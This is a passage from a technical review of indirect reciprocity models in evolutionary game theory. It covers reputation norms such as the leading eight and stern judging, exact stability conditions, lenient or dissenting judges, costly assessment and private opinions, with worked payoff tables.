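The sixteen also handle mistakes less well. Suppose that intended help fails once in a thousand times, and that observers misjudge donors and mislabel recipients, each at the same rate. About 4 encounters in a thousand then end in a refusal under the leading eight, compared with about 7 under the sixteen. Under both, a good person who wrongly gets a bad reputation goes without help once on average before recovering. Under the sixteen, that person also refuses to help someone else before recovering.

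### New reputations for recipients

Observers may also change their minds about the recipient. If a donor refuses to help, the recipient's reputation may improve because observers feel sympathy, or get worse because they infer that the recipient deserved it.

Adding a verdict on the recipient for each of the eight situations gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 norms, or 524,800 if norms that differ only by swapping the labels "good" and "bad" count as one. Murase and Hilbe found 2,944 that are cooperative and stable. Of these, 768 combine one of the leading eight with verdicts on recipients, and 1,536 do the same with one of the secondary sixteen. The remaining 640 judge donors in ways that would not sustain stable cooperation if recipients' reputations stayed fixed.

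The most useful change is to give a bad recipient a good reputation after a good donor refuses them. A bad person then recovers after their next encounter in either role, instead of having to wait for a turn as donor. Refusals in the example above fall from 4 in a thousand to 3, or to 2.5 if observers also keep a good opinion of a good recipient whom a good donor refuses. But the change also reduces the penalty for wrongly refusing to help. The refuser saves c and has only an even chance of being the recipient in the next encounter, so the expected loss is b/2. Norms with this change are therefore stable only if b is more than twice c.

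In one group of 128 norms, a good donor who refuses a bad recipient becomes bad, and the recipient becomes good. Refusing is still the donor's best choice, because helping would also make the donor bad and would cost c. Justified punishment, one of the four principles of the leading eight, is therefore not essential when recipients can recover in this way. These norms also require b to exceed 2c.

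### Judging by chance

Letting observers judge by chance makes the trade-off between stability and recovery from mistakes continuous. Murase and Hilbe illustrate it with a version of L2 that has three adjustable probabilities:

- p₁ is the probability that a good donor who refuses a good recipient stays good.
- p₃ is the probability that a bad donor who helps a good recipient becomes good.
- p₄ is the probability that a bad recipient becomes good after a good donor refuses to help.

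The norm is stable if b/c exceeds both 1 and (p₃ + p₄)/(1 − p₁). If each kind of mistake happens once in a thousand times, the number of refusals per thousand encounters is about 1 + (3 − p₁)/(p₃ + p₄). The sum p₃ + p₄ measures how easily people recover. Raising it reduces the number of refusals but raises the ratio of b to c that stability requires. Some values worked out from these formulas are:

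| How observers judge | p₁ | p₃ | p₄ | b/c must exceed | Refusals per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary L2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| They excuse half of unjustified refusals | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3.5 |
| They also accept only half of all apologies | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| They clear the name of a refused recipient | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |

Slow forgiveness can also make the secondary sixteen stable at lower benefits. In a version of the first of the sixteen, a bad donor who refuses a good recipient becomes good with probability p₃, and the norm is stable if b/c exceeds 1 + p₃. Lowering p₃ from 1 to 0.1 reduces this threshold from 2 to 1.1. However, by Murase and Hilbe's approximation for rare errors, one person who wrongly gets a bad reputation then causes about 20 refusals instead of 2.

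Second-order norms in which only donors get new reputations are stable at every b above c under the following conditions. Donors help good recipients and refuse bad ones. Observers always approve of helping a good recipient and never approve of refusing one. They approve of refusing a bad recipient at least some of the time, and they approve of helping a bad recipient no more often than they approve of refusing one. Simple standing and stern judging both qualify, as does every probabilistic rule between them. Shunning fails because its followers never approve of refusing a bad recipient. The qualifying norms all have the same action rule, so each is neutral in a population that follows another.

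### Three reputations instead of two

Murase and colleagues had already run the donor-only version of this test on a much larger set of norms, in which people can be good, neutral or bad. An assessment rule assigns one of these three reputations to each of the 18 combinations of two reputations and an action, so there are 3¹⁸ = 387,420,489 possible rules. After removing duplicates that differ only in the names of the labels, they combined the remaining 64,573,605 with 512 action rules and searched the resulting 33 billion or so norms on a supercomputer. They tested each norm that was cooperative enough against up to 511 rivals with other action rules, but none with a different assessment rule.

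They found 2,067,861 norms that were stable at every ratio of b to c they tried from 1.1 to 10. Some have no counterpart among the leading eight. Under one norm, a good donor who rightly refuses to help a bad recipient becomes neutral, and the next good donor then refuses to help this person too. Under another, a bad person must first help someone good to become neutral, and then refuse to help someone good to become good again. Recovery by refusal makes a norm with two reputations unstable when b is less than 2c, but a third reputation makes room for a single act of help during recovery, which is enough to cancel what the bad person saved by the original refusal.

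With three labels, there is also no guarantee of a single resting point. For some norms, the long-run reputations depended on the initial ones, so Murase and colleagues used the resting point reached when a third of the population starts with each label. Their stability results for those norms apply only to that resting point, because they did not test the others.

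## Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase's exact stability conditions of 2025

Murase and Hilbe's list of 24 norms is complete only when mistakes are very rare and nearly everyone cooperates. In 2025 Glynatsi and colleagues derived exact conditions for a norm to be stable at any error rate and any level of cooperation. These conditions also cover norms under which observers judge probabilistically.

There are infinitely many such norms, so nobody can test them one at a time. A complete answer is still possible because mutants and residents share one assessment rule. A rare mutant therefore faces a fixed environment, since it can't change the residents' behaviour or the community's standards. It can choose only whether to help in each situation.

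### What a good reputation is worth

Suppose Rosa has a good reputation and Karl a bad one, and both follow the resident norm from now on. Let v be the amount by which Rosa's total future payoff exceeds Karl's. Each total grows without limit as the games go on, but the difference converges to a finite value because the effect of today's reputations fades. In 2009, Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak used the totals themselves, so they needed a discount factor to keep them finite.

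In the next game, each of the two is equally likely to be the recipient or the donor.

- As recipients, they keep their reputations, so Rosa keeps her lead of v. She also receives help more often than Karl does. If the difference in probability is m, she gains bm on average.
- As donors, they both get new reputations. If Rosa helps more often than Karl by n, she pays cn more. If her chance of coming away with a good reputation exceeds his by k, her remaining lead is kv on average.

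Putting the two cases together gives

v = ½(bm + v) + ½(−cn + kv)

and solving for v gives

v = (bm − cn) / (1 − k)

The numerator is the net gain from a good reputation over one turn in each role, which is the benefit of extra help received minus the cost of any extra help given. The denominator accounts for how long the advantage lasts. If k is 0, a person's reputation after one turn as donor no longer depends on their earlier reputation. If k is close to 1, people tend to keep the reputation they have, and v becomes large.

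In the notation of Murase and Hilbe's calculation, where P is the probability of helping and r the probability of coming away good, the three differences are

m = h\*[P(G,G) − P(G,B)] + (1 − h\*)[P(B,G) − P(B,B)]

n = h\*[P(G,G) − P(B,G)] + (1 − h\*)[P(G,B) − P(B,B)]

k = h\*[r(G,G) − r(B,G)] + (1 − h\*)[r(G,B) − r(B,B)]

For a second-order norm with the discriminator rule, v reduces to b. Everyone helps the good and refuses the bad, so m is 1. Neither the donor's action nor how it is judged depends on the donor's own reputation, so n and k are 0. Murase (2024), in *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability*, reaches the same result without the algebra. A good reputation is worth exactly one act of help because a player is, on average, the recipient once before the next turn as donor, and that turn brings a new reputation that does not depend on the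 old one.

For the secondary sixteen, n is 1 when errors are very rare, so v is only b − c. Requiring v to exceed c gives their familiar threshold, b > 2c.

### The best action in four situations

A donor who helps pays c and changes the chance of a good verdict. Whether that is worthwhile depends on v and on the observers. Theorem 1 turns this into a test for the whole norm. With R as the probability of a good verdict, errors included, a norm is evolutionarily stable if and only if

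- [R(X,Y,help) − R(X,Y,refuse)] × v > c wherever the action rule prescribes help, and
- [R(X,Y,help) − R(X,Y,refuse)] × v < c wherever it prescribes refusal,

for all four combinations of the donor's reputation X and the recipient's reputation Y.

Universal defection passes at once, because v is 0.

The earlier example of stern judging, with 2% of verdicts reversed, b = 3 and c = 1, shows why four checks can replace a test of 15 mutants. Taking the right action instead of the wrong one raises the chance of a good verdict by 0.96. A good reputation is worth 3, so acting wrongly loses the donor 2.88 in expected future help. A donor who refuses a good recipient saves 1 and ends up 1.88 worse off, while one who helps a bad recipient loses another 1 and ends up 3.88 worse off.

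These two losses reproduce the earlier payoffs. ALLD makes the wrong choice only with good recipients, who are 98% of those it meets, so its shortfall against the residents is 0.98 × 1.88 = 1.84. ALLC makes the wrong choice only with the 2% who are bad, so its shortfall is 0.02 × 3.88 = 0.078. The mutant that helps only bad recipients makes both mistakes, so it suffers both losses.

The same reasoning applies to every other mutant. An action rule can differ from the residents' rule in one or more of the four situations, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 mutants, and each one's payoff loss is a weighted sum of at most four losses. If all four losses are positive, so is every such sum. The converse also holds. Errors make every situation arise occasionally, so if the prescribed action is not strictly best in one of them, a mutant that deviates only there earns at least as much as the residents. If donors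 can also punish, there are 3⁴ − 1 = 80 mutants but only eight comparisons, because each of the four situations has two wrong actions.

Glynatsi and colleagues point out that stable second-order norms with discriminators can sustain any level of cooperation, because the conditions restrict only the difference between two verdicts. Followers of shunning condemn anyone who refuses to help a good recipient, so helping the good is worthwhile. They also condemn anyone who meets a bad recipient, whether or not that person helps, so there is no reason to help the bad. In the example, shunning is as stable as stern judging, but by Murase's formula only half its followers have a good reputation, so they earn 1.00 each instead of 1.96.

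### Mistakes and the leading eight

Under both simple standing and stern judging, v is b, and only the condition for good recipients restricts b/c. Three kinds of mistake weaken the incentive to help them:

1. Observers reverse a verdict with probability μ. Help then earns a good reputation with probability 1 − μ and refusal with probability μ, a difference of 1 − 2μ.
2. Observers mistake a refusal for help with probability εDC. The difference shrinks by a factor of 1 − εDC, because some refusers get the credit for helping.
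3. Intended help fails with probability μe. The difference shrinks again, by a factor of 1 − μe, because some would-be helpers look like refusers. The expected cost and benefit of intending to help shrink by that factor as well, but these two changes cancel.

Helping good recipients is the best choice, and both norms are stable, when

b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2μ)(1 − μe)(1 − εDC)]

If all three error rates are 0.1, the denominator is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648 and the threshold is about 1.54. Help that costs 1 must then be worth at least 1.54 to the recipient, whereas without errors any benefit above 1 is enough. To check the formula, Glynatsi and colleagues fixed b/c at 1.25, varied the three error rates and calculated the payoffs of all 15 mutants each time. The norms were stable exactly where the formula predicts.

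The shared threshold is surprising because many earlier simulations had found stern judging to be the most successful of the leading eight. The two norms differ in how they treat a donor who helps a bad recipient. In the example with 2% of verdicts reversed, this mistake lowers the donor's payoff by 1 under simple standing, where observers approve of it, and by 3.88 under stern judging. The threshold is the same because the mistake lowers the payoff under both norms. But Glynatsi and colleagues found that mutants lose more on average under stern judging when every error rate is 0.1, b = 1, and c is either 0.2 or 0.6. They suggest that this larger loss may explain stern judging's success. In an infinite population any loss keeps mutants out, so the explanation would apply to finite populations, where a mutant that does only slightly worse can still spread by luck.

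For the other six norms, v depends on h\*, and the thresholds have no simple form. Working them out with all three error rates at 0.1 gives:

| Norm | Share with a good reputation | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| L1 (standing) | 84% | 1.63 |
| L2 (consistent standing) | 83% | 1.66 |
| L3 (simple standing) | 84% | 1.54 |
| L4 | 84% | 1.52 |
| L5 | 83% | 1.56 |
| L6 (stern judging) | 83% | 1.54 |
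| L7 (staying) | 81% | 1.31 |
| L8 (judging) | 80% | 1.32 |

L7 also has the widest stable region in Glynatsi and colleagues' numerical results. Under L7, a bad donor who meets a bad recipient stays bad whatever the donor does, and cannot recover until they meet a good recipient. Bad reputations therefore last longer, which makes a good reputation worth about 1.18 times as much as under L3 or L6, but a slightly larger share of people have bad reputations. L8 keeps bad donors bad in the same way. It comes second because its observers condemn good donors who help bad recipients, so a donor whose justified refusal is mistaken for help loses a good reputation.

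L1 and L2 rank last because their bad donors help everyone, including bad recipients, which makes a bad reputation matter less. When errors are frequent, L2 needs the highest benefit of the eight, although it was the most robust of them in Peña and colleagues' comparison across games.

### Punishment and missing information

The same method works if donors have a third option, paying α to make the recipient lose β. The numerator of v then has two more terms, one for the punishment that a good reputation averts and one for any extra punishing that good people do. (The paper's intermediate equation has α and β the wrong way round, but the final formula for v is correct.) In the limit of rare errors, the cooperative stable norms with deterministic verdicts fall into six classes:

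| Good donor, bad recipient | Bad donor, good recipient | Value of a good reputation | Stable if |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuse | help | b | b > c |
| punish | help | b + β | b + β exceeds c and α |
| refuse | refuse | b − c | b > 2c |
| punish | refuse | b − c + β | b + β exceeds 2c and c + α |
| refuse | punish | b − c + α | b > 2c − α |
| punish | punish | b − c + α + β | b + β exceeds 2c − α and c |

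The first class is the leading eight and the third is the secondary sixteen. In the last two classes, a bad donor recovers a good reputation by punishing a good recipient. Glynatsi and colleagues interpret this as an apology, which is an odd description because the punishment harms an innocent person. In the calculation, the punishment matters only because it lowers the donor's payoff. The more it lowers that payoff, the more a bad reputation hurts the donor.

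When errors are rare, the leading eight are already stable whenever b exceeds c, so punishment adds little. Murase found that it becomes useful when refusals are hard to detect. Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, and observers mistake 70% of refusals for help and reverse 2% of verdicts. Refusing a good recipient then reduces the chance of a good reputation by only 0.96 × 0.3 = 0.288. A good reputation is worth 3, so refusing loses the donor 0.86, which is less than the cost of helping. Norms that only refuse to help bad recipients are therefore unstable. If donors also punish bad recipients, at a cost of 1 to the donor and 2 to the recipient, a good reputation is worth 5. Refusing then loses the donor 1.44, and cooperation is stable. Residents earn 1.90 each, whereas people who never help earn nothing.

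In Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak's 2009 model, where punishment was seldom worthwhile, the errors were mistaken judgments, which expose innocent people to punishment. An undetected refusal harms no innocent person and only makes refusing more tempting, a temptation that punishment offsets.

Information can also be missing altogether. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) compares two ways this can happen, and the value of a good reputation explains why the results differ.

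In their first model, observers see each act only with some probability, and a donor whose act goes unseen keeps their old reputation. This does not change the stability conditions. If observers see half of all acts, each act is half as likely to affect the donor's reputation, but a reputation lasts twice as long and is therefore worth twice as much. With b = 3, a good reputation is worth 6 and each act has a 1/2 chance of being judged, so the expected value at stake is still 3.

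In the second model, people sometimes cannot find out the recipient's reputation, and in a fully cooperative population they must then help. A good reputation therefore brings extra help only when others know about it. If they know it with probability q, the expected gain from a good reputation falls to qb, and b/c must exceed 1/q. Nowak and Sigmund found the same threshold in 1998 in a different model. Kim and Murase show that norms with costly punishment can sustain cooperation at lower values of b/c in this model without reducing efficiency.

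### Norms under which every action rule earns the same

Theorem 1 requires strict inequalities. If instead

[R(X,Y,help) − R(X,Y,refuse)] × v = c

in all four situations, then helping and refusing are equally good everywhere. Every mutant earns exactly what the residents earn, whatever it does. Glynatsi and colleagues call such norms equalizers, after strategies for repeated two-player games that fix the opponent's payoff. An equalizer norm is a Nash equilibrium, since no mutant does better, but it fails the strict test.

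Image scoring becomes an equalizer if observers forgive refusals at a specific rate. Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) developed this norm, Generous Scoring, in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* as a counterpart to Generous Tit-for-Tat, which answers help with help and occasionally forgives a refusal. In the public model with assessment errors, the required rate is 1 − c/[(1 − 2μ)b], or about 65% when b = 3, c = 1 and 2% of verdicts are reversed (μ = 0.02).

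Cautious Scoring, another equalizer, has the same forgiveness rate for refusals of good recipients. Its observers are harsher when the recipient is bad: they approve of helping only 35% of the time and never approve of refusing. In both norms the difference between the verdicts on helping and refusing is the same in every situation, and just large enough to repay the cost of helping. With the same numbers, the two norms give these results:

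| Player | Share good under Generous Scoring | Payoff | Share good under Cautious Scoring | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident discriminator | 97% | 1.94 | 50% | 1.00 |
| ALLC | 98% | 1.94 | 67% | 1.00 |
| ALLD | 65% | 1.94 | 33% | 1.00 |

An ALLD mutant gets less help than the residents do, but it saves exactly enough by never helping to make up for this.

These mutants and Tom are all neutral, but for different reasons. ALLC and ALLD differ from the residents in behavior and reputation, and they earn the same payoff only because observers forgive exactly 65% of refusals. If observers forgive slightly more, ALLD earns more than the residents, and if they forgive slightly less, ALLC does. Tom behaves exactly as the residents do, so he earns the same payoff under every norm with shared reputations, at any b, c and error rate.

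The two ties also differ in what happens once mutants become common. If reputations are external and unconditional helpers drift up to 10% of a population that uses Generous Scoring, only 90% of donors treat good and bad recipients differently, so a good reputation is worth 2.7 instead of 3. Helping raises the chance of a good reputation by a third, so it returns 0.9, less than its cost of 1, and ALLD has the highest payoff. If people like Tom drift to 10% or even 90%, nobody's payoff changes, as long as reputations remain external.

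Schmid and colleagues first derived Generous Scoring in a model with private opinions, where the distinction between action-rule and assessment-only mutants matters less. Everyone in that model helps exactly those they think well of, so players differ only in how they form opinions. If people interact often enough, no single deviator can do better than a population of Generous Scorers, even with a more complex rule. For a large population and many rounds, the forgiveness rate has the same form as in the public model, except that the chance of misperceiving an act replaces μ.

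Random forgiveness does more harm when observers also consider the recipient's reputation. In their other 2021 study, Schmid and colleagues simulated followers of L1 who held private opinions and individually forgave 5% of the acts they would normally condemn. Without any errors, the followers came to regard one another as bad 4.1% of the time, whereas they never did so without forgiveness. They also regarded defectors as good 7.2% of the time. This problem cannot arise under public assessment, because the whole community forgives the same person at the same moment.

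### What the conditions assume

Glynatsi and colleagues state three limits on their result. The first is that it assumes one norm prevails and mutants are rare, so at most two norms are present at a time. They calculate the value v for a population in which all donors follow the same action rule. In a mixture of action rules, v would depend on who follows which rule, as in the Generous Scoring example above, and would change as the mixture evolved. They leave populations with several action rules, or several complete norms, to future work.

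Reputations must also be binary. The difference in value between "good" and "bad" then measures everything a donor can gain or lose from a verdict, whereas three labels would require a separate difference for each pair.

Finally, the analysis assumes that assessment is public, which Glynatsi and colleagues call "a strong idealization". They expect their analysis to be useful for private assessment too, because Murase and Hilbe showed in 2024 how to treat both cases in one framework. But an analysis that varies only the action rule cannot determine what Tom earns once he acts on his own opinions.

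## Shared reputations when different judges become common or judging is costly

Selection neither favours nor removes people like Tom, so in a finite population their way of judging can become common by chance. The rare-mutant test does not cover that case. Peña and colleagues suppose that a new reputation reaches everyone "for instance, through gossip or a central authority". Once dissenters are common, these two routes can lead to different outcomes, because gossip spreads the verdict of whoever was watching, whereas officials can go on applying the old rule.

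### A neighbour who approves of everyone

Suppose that a randomly chosen neighbour watches each act and the whole street adopts that neighbour's verdict. Most people are stern judges, but a share x judge like Vera, who approves of everyone whatever they do. All of them are discriminators, and observers accidentally reverse 2% of verdicts. A donor then comes away with a good reputation with these probabilities:

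| What the donor does | Stern observer | Vera | Observer chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Refuses a good recipient | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 + 0.96x |
| Helps a bad recipient | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 + 0.96x |
| Refuses a bad recipient | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Discriminators help the good and refuse the bad, and Vera judges both actions as the stern judges do. So 98% of people have a good reputation whatever x is. Everyone looks up the same reputations, so Vera and her neighbours all earn 0.98(b − c), and selection doesn't change x.

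What x does change is the penalty for refusing a good recipient. Helping instead of refusing raises the donor's chance of a good reputation by 0.96(1 − x), which shrinks as people like Vera spread. Glynatsi and colleagues do not work out this case, but their Theorem 1 covers probabilistic assessment rules, and a mixture of judges is one. A good reputation is still worth b, so it follows from the theorem that discrimination is stable only while

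(1 − x) × 0.96 × b > c

The limit on x is about 48% if b/c is 2, 65% if it is 3, and 79% if it is 5. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are:

| Share who judge like Vera | Discriminators, of either kind | Rare ALLC mutant | Rare ALLD mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.96 | 1.88 | 0.12 |
| 25% | 1.96 | 1.90 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 1.96 | 1.91 | 1.53 |
| 65% | 1.96 | 1.92 | 1.95 |
| 75% | 1.96 | 1.93 | 2.23 |

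Defectors invade above 65%. One can't predict this from the residents' own payoffs or from how often they help each other, because Vera's leniency only matters for acts that residents don't intend.

Vera does more harm than an observer who misses the act. Kim and Murase found that unseen acts leave the stability conditions unchanged, because old reputations then last longer. Vera's verdict replaces the old reputation with a good one, so a defector's bad reputation does not last. If b/c is 2 and half of all acts go unseen, the expected value at stake in helping is still 1.92 times its cost. If Vera and people like her judge that half instead, it is only 0.96 times the cost, and defectors can invade.

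### Other kinds of dissenter

Not every dissenter is dangerous. The same derivation gives these results when stern judges share the street with people who follow another of the familiar assessment rules:

| Dissenters' rule | Share with a good reputation when x is 50% | Mutant that can eventually invade | Limit on x if b/c = 2 | Limit on x if b/c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of everyone (Vera) | 98% | ALLD | 48% | 79% |
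| Image scoring (Tom) | 96% | ALLC | 76% | 60% |
| Shunning | 96% | none | none | none |
| Simple standing | 98% | none | none | none |

When enough people judge like Tom, unconditional helpers invade, as they do when everyone uses image scoring. A larger benefit makes this happen sooner because it makes a good reputation more valuable, so donors have more reason to earn one by helping people with bad reputations. When people judge like Vera, a larger benefit has the opposite effect.

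Everyone's payoff also falls as Tom's way of judging spreads. With b = 3 and c = 1, it drops from 1.96 to 1.92 when half the street judges as he does, because observers then condemn some people for justified refusals to help. Stern judges lose exactly as much as Tom does, so the loss does not limit his share of the population.

In an infinite population, these shares would never drift. In a street of 50, still with b = 3 and c = 1, defectors can invade once 33 people judge like Vera. If neighbours with equal payoffs copy one another at random, the expected number of people who judge like Vera stays constant, so starting from one, the number reaches 33 before it reaches zero with probability 1/33. Any one newcomer is unlikely to spread that far, but newcomers keep arriving, so the chance that one eventually does grows over time.

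Vera earns exactly the same payoff as her neighbours, even in a street of 50. Tom earns slightly more than his neighbours because he never judges himself, so he escapes the unfair verdicts he gives others. When he is the only one who judges his way, this adds about 0.001 to a payoff of 1.96.

### Simulations in which everyone chooses how to judge

In *Cooperation with Bottom-up Reputation Dynamics*, Xu, García and Handfield (2019) studied this kind of drift in simulated evolution. Their players choose among 64 strategies, each combining one of four action rules with one of the 16 second-order assessment rules. After a game, each player uses their own assessment rule to judge their partner and reports the partner's new reputation to the community. Players tend to copy those who earn more, and occasionally try a random strategy.

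With b/c = 5 and intended help failing 8% of the time, cooperation in small populations was only 7% of the level reached when everyone had to use the best single assessment rule. In populations of more than 50, it was about 3% of that level. Defecting strategies made up more than 80% of the long-run population.

Defectors could not directly invade a population of discriminators who all used the same assessment rule, whether stern judging, simple standing, image scoring or shunning. But mutants with the same action rule and a different assessment rule could drift into each of these populations. In a typical collapse, such a mutant first took over by chance, and defectors then invaded a population that no longer penalized them.

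Xu and colleagues assumed that new strategies appear so rarely that the population never contains more than two at once. Drift must therefore leave only one strategy before a defector can arrive. The calculation for Vera suggests that defectors can enter earlier, once about four in five people judge as she does when b/c = 5.

Restricting the available assessment rules brought much of the cooperation back:

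| Assessment rules that players could use | Cooperation, relative to the best imposed rule |
|---|---|
| Stern judging, simple standing | 85% |
| Stern judging, simple standing, shunning | 46% |
| Stern judging, simple standing, image scoring | 36% |
| Stern judging, image scoring | 36% |
| All 16 | 3–7% |

The first row fits the derivation above, in which followers of simple standing do no harm among stern judges. The damage from shunning needs a different explanation, because shunning does not by itself let defectors in. But at the error rates that Xu and colleagues used, only about one person in ten in a large population of shunners would have a good reputation, so shunners would rarely help each other.

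Xu and colleagues compare a reputation system to a public good and misleading reports to pollution. In their model, reporting doesn't reduce the reporter's payoff, so misleading reporters do no better or worse than others, and misleading reporting can spread by drift.

The tie can also hold when reputations combine many observers' judgements. *Making public reputation out of private assessments* (Mun, Le and Baek, 2024) defines a person's reputation as the average of everyone's private opinions, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one simulation, 45 of 50 players used simple standing, and the other five, the mutants, moved each of its verdicts 5% of the way towards the opposite one. When donors and observers relied on the averages, the two groups' payoffs were statistically indistinguishable. The mutants' opinions affect the average, but everyone acts on the same average. When players relied on their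 own opinions instead, the mutants did worse.

### Institutions that set reputations

Kessinger and Plotkin (2024), in *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation*, have an institution with Q members judge people. Each member assesses one of a person's recent acts, and the institution declares the person good if at least q members approve. The members follow stern judging, so drift in the public's private views does not affect reputations.

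This protection depends on how the members decide. Suppose that the street instead fills a committee of three by lot, each member votes by their own standards, and the majority verdict becomes public. Under the same assumptions as before, the share of people like Vera at which defectors can invade is:

| b/c | One random observer | Majority of three random observers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 50% |
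| 3 | 65% | 62% |
| 5 | 79% | 72% |

Under majority vote, people who judge differently have little influence on reputations while they are a minority, but disproportionate influence once they are the majority. A committee drawn from the public therefore can't replace a fixed rule.

Some models give each group its own rule. In *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a random member of each group judges an act and broadcasts the verdict within the group. All members use the group's rule, so the model cannot include a lone dissenter like Tom. People who switch groups then act on a different set of reputations, so they may help different people and earn a different payoff. Selection can therefore favor one group's rule over another's.

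### When judging costs something

Up to this point, judging has been free. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, let it cost k per round. One assessment system watches every game and keeps a shared list of who is good and who is bad. Members of an infinite population follow one of four strategies:

- Paying discriminators help the good, refuse the bad and pay k towards the system.
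- Evading discriminators help and refuse the same people but pay nothing.
- Cooperators help everyone and pay nothing.
- Defectors help no one and pay nothing.

Paying and evading discriminators read the same list and treat everyone alike, so they have good reputations equally often and receive equal help. But the evaders keep k, so they earn exactly k more than the payers under every assessment rule, however small k is and whatever else the population contains. Payers die out, the system loses its funding, and cooperation collapses. Suzuki and Kimura found the same problem in 2013.

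Tom ties with the residents for the same reason that evaders and payers do equally well in the donation game itself. Any other gain or loss, however small, then decides who spreads. But a cost evader is not an assessment-only mutant:

| | Assessment-only mutant | Cost evader |
|---|---|---|
| Whom they help | the same people as residents | the same people as residents |
| How they would judge | by a different rule | by the residents' rule |
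| What they pay for judging | the same as residents | nothing |
| Payoff compared with residents | equal | higher by k |
| Why their share changes | chance | selection |
| Effect when common | verdicts follow a different rule | nobody funds the verdicts |

Evaders accept the community's standards but differ from other members in whether they pay. This choice is part of neither the action rule towards recipients nor the assessment rule. Ohtsuki and Iwasa's 4,096 norms do not include it, so a test against the other 15 action rules would miss evaders.

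One person could be both kinds of mutant. If observers had to spend their own time watching, someone who said "good" without looking would judge as Vera does and also save that time. Selection would then favour leniency, which spread only by drift in the earlier example.

### Making evaders pay

Sasaki and colleagues fix their model by adding a stage before each game in which everyone can pay into a central account. The system labels those who pay "nice" and those who don't "nasty", separately from the usual good and bad. Discriminators now help only people who are both good and nice, and observers treat refusing a nasty person as justified. Donors can therefore punish people who didn't pay by refusing to help them, without losing money or reputation.

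If the system never mislabels anyone at the first stage, evaders receive no help from discriminators at all. Evading discriminators still help the people who paid, so they now do worse than defectors, and defectors become the rivals to beat. Write e for the probability that intended help fails. Under either simple standing or stern judging, a population of paying discriminators resists small numbers of all three rivals if

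k < (b − c)(1 − e)/(1 + e)

Sasaki and colleagues use b = 1.5, c = 1, e = 0.01 and k = 0.3 as an example. The right side is then 0.49, so the condition holds. Among paying discriminators, the payoffs work out at:

| Rare strategy or resident | Without the first stage | With the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Paying discriminator (resident) | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Evading discriminator | 0.49 | −0.98 |
| Defector | depends on the assessment rule | 0 |

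Even with the repair, a population may not reach this state. With these numbers and simple standing, about 61.5% of all starting mixtures lead to it. Any mixture of defectors and evading discriminators is also an equilibrium. In such a mixture nobody has paid, so everyone is nasty and the evaders refuse to help anyone, as defectors do.

Kessinger and Plotkin reach a similar result with a tax and imperfect enforcement. In their model, private stern judging yields no lasting cooperation, so people would accept a tax as large as the whole gain from shared reputations to keep the institution. With b = 3, c = 1, a one-member institution and 2% of assessments wrong, this maximum tax is 1.96 per round. Evaders who are caught get a bad reputation. If the tax is a share r of the maximum, discriminators who evade it cannot invade as long as an audit catches them with probability greater than r.

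Under Kessinger and Plotkin's payoff formulas, somewhat less auditing is enough. The audit probability need only exceed r(1 − c/b), because an evader who is caught loses help worth b, while the tax is a share of the smaller gain b − c. If the tax takes half the maximum, catching slightly more than one in three of these evaders per round keeps them out. Members may also sell good reputations, and anyone who pays would then get the same approval that Vera gives for free. Kessinger and Plotkin find that regular audits of the members can keep bribers from spreading.

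A central account is not essential either. In *Social Norms of Cooperation with Costly Reputation Building* (Santos, Pacheco and Santos, 2018), the recipient decides whether to pay to report what the donor did. If the recipient doesn't report, the community guesses, with even odds, whether the donor helped. Donors can usually anticipate whether a recipient will report, for instance from past reviews on an online platform.

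Helping someone who will stay silent gains the donor nothing, so the successful strategies help only good recipients who are likely to report. The help that reporting attracts then outweighs its cost. In populations of 50 with b = 5 and c = 1, only stern judging, simple standing, and simple standing with the labels swapped sustained much cooperation. Under stern judging, some cooperation survived even when a report cost a fifth as much as helping and donors misjudged recipients' intentions about 10% of the time. Recipients could withhold a report but not falsify one. The same assessment rule applied to everyone's acts, so the model excludes assessment-only mutants.

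Both repairs are vulnerable to people who contribute to the system themselves but also help evaders, who don't contribute. Sasaki and colleagues call these people non-linking discriminators. When everyone contributes, non-linking discriminators never meet an evader, so they behave just like the residents and can enter the population by drift. If they became common, evaders would receive help again.

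Mistakes can break this tie, but the two studies differ on which players benefit. Preliminary results from Sasaki and colleagues suggest that errors in the first stage or in its labels favour the residents. Santos and colleagues find that mistakes slightly favour the more generous players, because a recipient who seems likely to stay silent sometimes reports after all, and a donor who has refused to help then gets a bad reputation.

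## How private opinions let a mutant that only judges differently invade

Tom and Vera earn what their neighbours earn as long as the whole street looks up the same reputations before anyone lends a tool. Suppose instead that people act on their private opinions of one another. Vera is still only one person, so her approval has no effect on what her neighbours think of Rosa or Karl. The premise on which Murase and Hilbe left out assessment-only mutants in 2023 still holds. But Vera now acts on her own opinions, so judging differently changes whom she helps. Since she likes nearly everybody, she helps more often than her neighbours do, and they judge her by what they see her do.

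Murase and Hilbe calculated what a mutant can earn in this situation in their 2024 model of opinion synchronization. The model covers second-order norms in a large population and several ways of forming opinions, from fully independent judgments to a single shared reputation.

### When opinions are independent

In the "solitary observation" version, one randomly chosen person watches each act and updates their own opinion of the donor, and nobody else learns of the act. Alice and Charlie therefore form their opinions of Bob from different acts, so Alice's opinion doesn't help predict Charlie's.

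Suppose all residents are discriminators with the same assessment rule, and a share h of their opinions is good. A rare mutant, whatever its norm, helps residents with frequency g. When Charlie, a resident, watches the mutant, he thinks well of the recipient with probability h. Because opinions are independent, this probability is the same whether the mutant helps or refuses. With R as the probability of a good verdict, errors included, the share of residents who think well of the mutant settles at

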